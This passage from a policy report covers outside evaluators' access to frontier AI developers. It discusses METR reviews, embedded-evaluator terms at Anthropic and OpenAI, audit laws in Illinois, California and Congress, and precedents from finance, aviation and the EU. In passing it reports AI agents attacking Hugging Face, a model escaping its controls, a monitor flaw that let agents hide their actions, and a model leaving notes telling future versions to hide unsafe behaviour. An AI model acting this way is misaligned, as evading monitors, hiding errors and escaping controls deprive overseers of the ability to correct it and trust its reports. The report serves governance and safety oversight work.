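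This was much more informative than the news that a company's agents had broken into a website. Better isolation is needed if an agent accidentally gets out of a test, but if hundreds of agents work together, developers also need a way to monitor groups. However, OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have revealed without the investigators.

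The investigators could not read all the evidence themselves. To finish in six days, each of the three would have had to read about 3,900 messages and files a day, or one every seven seconds for eight hours. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what a large group of AI agents was doing.

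Small mistakes of this kind probably do not affect the finding that many agents cooperated. The figure of 700 and the explanation of the agents' motive are less certain, because both depend on interpreting a huge number of records. More days on site and better tools for analysing the records would both have helped.

### Where access made a difference

The table sorts the main questions in these cases by what access did to the public account.

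| Question | Public account or company's first answer | Finding after access | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How great was the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1? | Very low | METR agreed | Confirmed |
| How great was the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6? | Very low | METR agreed, partly because of the model's record in public use | Confirmed |
| How great was the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research? | Very low | METR agreed, but not because of the report's evidence | Confirmed |
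| How great was the misalignment risk in August 2026? | Low | METR agreed but questioned the method | Confirmed |
| Had training put pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought? | Negligible, in a confidential answer | Perhaps more than negligible | Overturned before publication |
| How well could Opus 4.6 hide a side task? | Much better than earlier models | Probably less well than Anthropic had reported | Overturned in part |
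| Had AI sped up Anthropic's research past its threshold? | Not in August 2026 | Perhaps by October | Overturned or overtaken by events |
| Did redactions hide anything that mattered? | Readers could not tell | Very little in the two sabotage reviews, most of the key evidence in November 2026 | Could not ask without access |
| Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | No outside assessment | Plausibly a small one | Could not ask without access |
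| How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI? | Outsiders lacked the data | About 80%, very uncertain | Could not ask without access |
| How many agents attacked Hugging Face, and why? | Only OpenAI had the records | About 700, mainly to understand the scoring | Could not ask without access |

All four confirmations concern broad verdicts about catastrophe. They are weaker evidence for the companies' own assessments than they look, because METR could often rely on public evidence that the models were not yet capable enough to cause great harm. It cited Opus 4's limited abilities as a reason for its first verdict, and its own tests of Opus 4.6 for its third. As models improve, this kind of reassurance will become less available, and METR would have to rely more on a company's monitoring and alignment tests, the parts of the argument it criticised most.

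The corrections concern narrower facts, such as a test score or a detail of training, and none reversed METR's verdict on a model. They still matter to anyone who reuses those facts, for example a researcher comparing the published score for Opus 4.6 with a competitor's.

The table cannot show how often public accounts are wrong, because the reviewers chose few of the cases. Anthropic wrote the arguments that METR reviewed and invited it to study the acceleration, while OpenAI decided to let investigators examine the Hugging Face attack. METR set the question for the Frontier Risk Report, but the report covered only companies that agreed to take part, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could have declined. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not appear in any of these reviews. The next investigation also depends on consent, because METR will examine the four incidents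 in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations under an agreement that Anthropic signed after disclosing them.

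## What do the agreements for evaluators inside the companies allow?

METR and the company involved agreed separate terms for each earlier review. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would work in their offices and publish their findings. Anthropic has since given one outside team access close to an employee's, and OpenAI has agreed to four narrower pilots.

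### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Reuters reports that Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

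On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors, its word for evaluators, should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI soon added conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as the report came out, but less sense for a finding that staff ignored a safety policy, where it mainly protects the company's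 reputation.

OpenAI also said that assessors should control their findings and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. These principles conflict whenever the evidence for a finding is sensitive.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this measure as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Reuters points out that it does not say how the reviews should work.

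The Accord therefore asks for much less than Amodei and Altman promised. If the fictional company Larkspur hired an auditor to check one safety document, it could say it had kept the Accord. Under Altman's promise, the auditor could also read staff messages and system logs, and might discover that the model Heron had twice switched off a logging tool.

### The negotiations over publication

The companies then had to turn their promises into contracts. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

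The sources said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One precaution under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but would also hear what staff told the evaluator, so some staff would probably say less.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic told Reuters it was inaccurate to say that it had sought significant control in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, as well as what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential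 information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies do not rule out the sources' account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and the value of OpenAI's assurance depends on what OpenAI considers confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If Larkspur used such a contract and classed every internal test result as confidential, an evaluator could report that it was worried about Heron's hacking ability, but it would need Larkspur's consent to report that Heron had succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts.

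Readers especially need to see the evidence when experts have no agreed way to reach a conclusion. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. An evaluator's verdict on this risk rests largely on judgement, which other researchers can test only if they see the evidence behind it.

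On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

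Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second.

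Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

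Reuters says that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, whereas UA.News says that Anthropic may remove these from a report. The difference matters because METR can describe the importance of missing information only if it has seen it. For example, if Anthropic's lawyers had written a memo about an incident and METR could not see it, METR might not know whether the memo contradicted what staff had said.

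Even with these limits, the arrangement is a large improvement on most earlier outside reviews. On Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels, it comes closest to AAL-2, which is based on internal records and interviews. It falls short of AAL-3, which would give METR authority to examine anything.

METR started its review of Anthropic's pace of progress in August under a much broader redaction clause, so its heavily redacted November report is not a good test of the new, narrower terms. A report under those terms should show whether METR can publish more.

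Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. Krell's company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in more testing. But his point is reasonable, since three reviewers had to hand much of their analysis of a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, to AI agents.

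Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. For now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

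### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's terms had already improved during 2026. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, someone accompanied the two researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

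The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

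On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organisations study how models behave or how they work internally.

**Apollo** will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
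- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors would miss an attempt, a record with no attempts in it proves very little.

OpenAI has reason to test these claims. It previously reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will receive code, datasets and training records, and will be able to question checkpoints, which are versions of models saved partway through training.

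**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful results.) METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. They have also provisionally agreed on a second, wider test of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet agreed on its scope.

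**Transluce** will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Its team will have six weeks, starting in early December, which is longer than the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will see raw chains of thought, selected test results and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

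**Goodfire** will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This makes it closer to technical help than to a review, so the table below compares only the other three pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
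|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | A first phase covering one training run | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams use | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
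| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not among the items OpenAI lists for this assessment | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Approval or attestation | No veto over findings | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI's general procedure for confirming what staff say | OpenAI's general procedure for confirming what staff say |
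| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to describe limits | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | Can disclose major redactions | Can report refused access and the effect of redactions |
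| Funding | METR takes no payment | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | METR takes no payment | Unpaid; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| Cooling-off | Companies discussed a ban on simultaneous work at competitors | Covered by OpenAI's general protocols | Covered by OpenAI's general protocols | Covered by OpenAI's general protocols |

A cooling-off rule makes evaluators wait before taking certain other work, so that they cannot move directly from seeing one company's secrets to seeing a competitor's. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on working at two companies at once would presumably have to apply to individual evaluators. A strict rule could still leave too few qualified people to do the work.

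To see how the attestation rule works, suppose that Larkspur used Apollo's terms and an engineer told an evaluator over lunch that Heron had switched off its logging tool a third time. If Larkspur had not approved the engineer for such conversations in advance, the evaluator would have to involve the company before discussing the claim in any depth. The evaluator could then publish the claim only if Larkspur formally confirmed it or if other evidence, such as a system log, independently established it. If Larkspur refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

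The rule has a legitimate purpose, because staff can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour. But it also gives the company control over claims based only on employees' memories. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard, since several refusals on one subject would give readers good reason to be suspicious.

OpenAI can withhold records from Apollo if sharing them is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold them merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because a training record could contain both a trade secret and evidence of a failure, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding the record without seeing it.

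Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which is a greater loss for the public. Its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they found that it deceived its monitors while the released models did not, their public report could include only the reassuring finding about the released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. The committee has independent oversight of OpenAI, but it is part of the organisation under review.

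### The case that OpenAI fell short

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who could talk about the company only with approved colleagues and could not use Slack would struggle to do an ordinary job there.

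The clearest support for this criticism comes from Transluce, an assessor, which writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that independent researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

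thezvi also objects to what OpenAI chose to have examined. None of the four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor could confirm that OpenAI's monitors work well and never learn whether managers had ignored an alert to meet a release date. METR's scope at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

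OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learnt to help establish industry best practices. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved, and can request a formal statement about something they have learnt informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

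The lack of standards explains why the contracts differ, but not why they allow so much less access than Altman promised. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards, and a month earlier it had given six outsiders access close to an employee's. OpenAI may have had good practical reasons to start small. It was the target of California's lawsuit and had recently paused training after a model escaped its controls, so its security staff were already busy.

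OpenAI also said that the pilots supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those commitments are weaker than Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention, as thezvi points out. The pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord, which did not specify any level of access. They also improve on OpenAI's own terms from the summer, since assessors can now tell readers about redactions.

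### The three dismissed researchers

The announcement came soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that conducted the investigation.

According to thezvi, the researchers were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. An employer can have good grounds for such a dismissal, because a safety researcher who gave outsiders a training method or a customer's data without permission could do damage even with good intentions.

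The three researchers publicly criticize OpenAI's promise to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not simply hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why those talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said that nobody had a good answer. All three said that the structure of the pilots makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

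The researchers know how OpenAI handles outside reviewers, but they also have a grievance against the company. Readers can easily check the researchers' criticism of the pilots against the published terms, but the reason for their dismissal is harder to check because there is no public record of what they shared, with whom, or whether OpenAI's rules allowed it.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk to an evaluator. SB 53 protects staff who report to California's Attorney General or federal authorities, so an employee who confides in someone from Apollo or METR may not be protected. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing which conversations with an embedded evaluator are safe.

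### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator with excellent access may still be reluctant to criticise a company that chose it or pays it. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organisations to admit. OpenAI also approves the individuals Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are ordinary for people who handle trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to turn away a known critic.

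Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even if nobody says so. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. An evaluator can therefore soften a report even if the contract gives the company no control over the text.

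Non-profit evaluators try to avoid financial dependence on the companies by refusing payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for even the most demanding kind of audit for years, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Losing a company's goodwill would therefore not threaten METR's finances, but METR would still lose its access to that company.

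Accenture's position is more complicated because Anthropic will pay it directly and is also its business partner. In September, Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

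Anthropic's post says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet this test. But a critical report could harm the joint business that both companies want to grow, which gives Accenture a reason for caution even if it could easily survive without Anthropic. Readers should at least see the value of that business alongside any report Faculty publishes.

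Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories call for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The signatories also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to break this last condition, whereas METR's arrangement meets it. The signatories who work as evaluators have an interest in keeping large consulting firms out of their field, but a rule against conflicting business would also make their own reports more credible.

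thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire is still in a poor position to act as a public watchdog, because OpenAI might want to buy it and OpenAI's researchers are its main readers.

### What Google, Meta and xAI have agreed to

Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord does not commit them to giving evaluators employee-like access or letting evaluators publish without approval.

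Google and Meta opened their internal models to METR for a limited period for its Frontier Risk Report, but this did not commit them to another review. xAI did not take part. By early December 2026, no agreement to embed evaluators at any of the three companies had become public.

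## Could the law give an independent body a right to non-public information?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to give an outside evaluator access. Illinois will require large developers to give an outside auditor access from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Under both measures, the developer hires the auditor that gets access. A reporting body that wanted the same records for an index or an expert review would still need the developer's permission.

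### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of it follows California's SB 53. Its new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, no earlier American law required this of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

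The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires an audit of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act.

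The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The text does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, and list its methods and the information it reviewed. Much of what the auditor examines depends on what the company promised. If the fictional developer Larkspur had promised in its framework to investigate every monitoring failure, an auditor would ask for the records of the two times the model Heron switched off a logging tool. If Larkspur had promised only to "consider risks from internal use", the auditor might have no reason to ask for them.

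California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate and regulate independent verification organisations, which are auditors the agency considers expert enough to judge risks from AI. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Under AB 1405, it will also keep a registry of AI auditors, who must be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

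These two laws mainly concern auditors' credentials, which would help a customer or a court decide whose report to trust but would not give an auditor access to a developer's files. An auditor on the California list would still need a contract, or a law like the one in Illinois, to settle what it could see, who would pay and what it could publish.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

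The bill would require a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months, to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would examine internal use as well as public releases and report at least every six months.

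| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow the Act's rules and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, monitoring and fixes good enough? |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Same, unredacted and on request |
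| Who pays | The developer; payment cannot depend on the result | Same as Illinois | The developer hires the verifier; regulations would make verifiers disclose their funding |
| Who receives the full report | The developer | The developer; the text is inconsistent about the government | The developer and the government at the same time |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois |
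| Who can ask for a review of redactions | No procedure | No procedure | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |

The bill is inconsistent about what a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive. One clause would give the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the yearly audit, but another would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

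The government would receive the licensed verifier's report on the same day as the developer, so the developer could not withhold a bad one. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The bill counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report many of the 80 or more cases mentioned in California's lawsuit.

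The bill had not become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November, with a floor vote in December. Trahan published an outline of changes on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no new text had followed.

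If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, an incoming member of the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects supporters of regulation to struggle, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry.

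### Why access does not include a right to publish

An Illinois auditor could read every document it needed and still have no right to publish anything. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid it to copy documents or take notes, and impose confidentiality. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the same redacted version, so they cannot easily tell whether the redactions are fair. If they obtain the full report, the public cannot request it under the state's freedom of information law.

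Suppose an auditor wrote that Heron had switched off its logging tool twice and that Larkspur's staff had taken nine days to notice. Larkspur might redact the nine-day delay on cybersecurity grounds. It would have to describe and justify the redaction, but the Act gives the auditor no right to tell readers that the justification was poor.

METR has better terms than this at Anthropic, where it can publicly dispute a redaction. Illinois law sets only a minimum, so a company could give an auditor the same freedom, but it could also cite the statute and refuse. The Act would improve more clearly on the terms of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions agreed in advance and did not let them query the main model involved. An Illinois auditor could demand any materials its task reasonably required, though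 that task would be to check compliance, not to investigate an attack.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a verifier's redacted report, but neither the verifier nor a member of the public could start a review. The Under Secretary could read the original in private and would have 30 days to decide whether the redactions were justified. A developer that broke the publication rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill would exempt the verifier's reports and supporting materials from federal freedom-of-information requests.

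A start-up investor's opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert should decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. That would take the decision away from the company, which has the most to lose from publication. The expert would need to understand the model well enough to recognise a dangerous detail, so this would add to the work of a small group of specialists.

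### An auditor hired by the company

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for the Illinois and federal audits. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Each company hires and pays an accounting firm, which can inspect its books and question its staff. The firm keeps its working papers confidential, but it writes its own opinion, which the company must publish in full.

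Investors therefore get a signed opinion on every listed company, in a standard form that makes unusual opinions easy to spot. The system has also failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 39% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so the share of company accounts that are wrong is probably far below 39%. Even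 so, the board found these problems in a mature profession with agreed standards and two decades of inspections, neither of which AI auditors have.

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

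The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show which one had the largest effect. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model. But Illinois could adopt the central idea by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

### An agency that publishes aggregated findings

A public agency could instead collect confidential reports and publish what it learns without naming anyone. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had not shared the warning with others.

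Pilots did not want to confess errors to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, therefore runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, publish many of the reports in a database, and warn the industry about urgent hazards. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty for it.

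The system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about errors that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. NASA cautions that, because reporting is voluntary, the totals do not show how often a problem occurs. Warnings also do not guarantee action. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years.

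California's annual summary of critical safety incidents will be a less detailed version of this. NASA publishes individual accounts, which let other pilots learn from the mistake, whereas SB 53 requires only anonymised and aggregated information. AI developers are also harder to anonymise than pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but perhaps half a dozen companies could have trained a model that broke into a government website. An agency that wanted to protect Larkspur's identity might have to remove the details that made the incident informative.

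A similar reporting system for AI would probably get its best reports from engineers, who are more like pilots than the companies are. The system would need to protect engineers from their employers as well as from the government.

### A right for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the right a reporting body would want. It lets researchers obtain non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health.

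Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that they can protect the data and need it for their study. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

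The researchers choose the question, and they must make their results available to the public free of charge. Neither is true of an auditor in Illinois. Experts whom the EU's AI Office appoints to test a model don't choose the question either, because the Commission sets it.

The EU adopted the law in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for non-public data under it until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A simpler right to study public data started earlier but met resistance. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers.

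Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines, so it does not give researchers a general right to an AI developer's training records or incident logs. A similar law for frontier developers would also have to address the fact that researchers cannot request records they do not know exist. The EU's detailed rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. If Larkspur had to list "cases in which a model disabled monitoring" among its records, a research group could ask for the number of cases without knowing that there were any.

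This design is the most useful of the three for a body that publishes comparisons, because the body could ask every company the same question and publish the answers. An application could take months, so the design is a poor way to find out quickly whether a model is safe to release. Illinois, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all chosen to build on auditing instead.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

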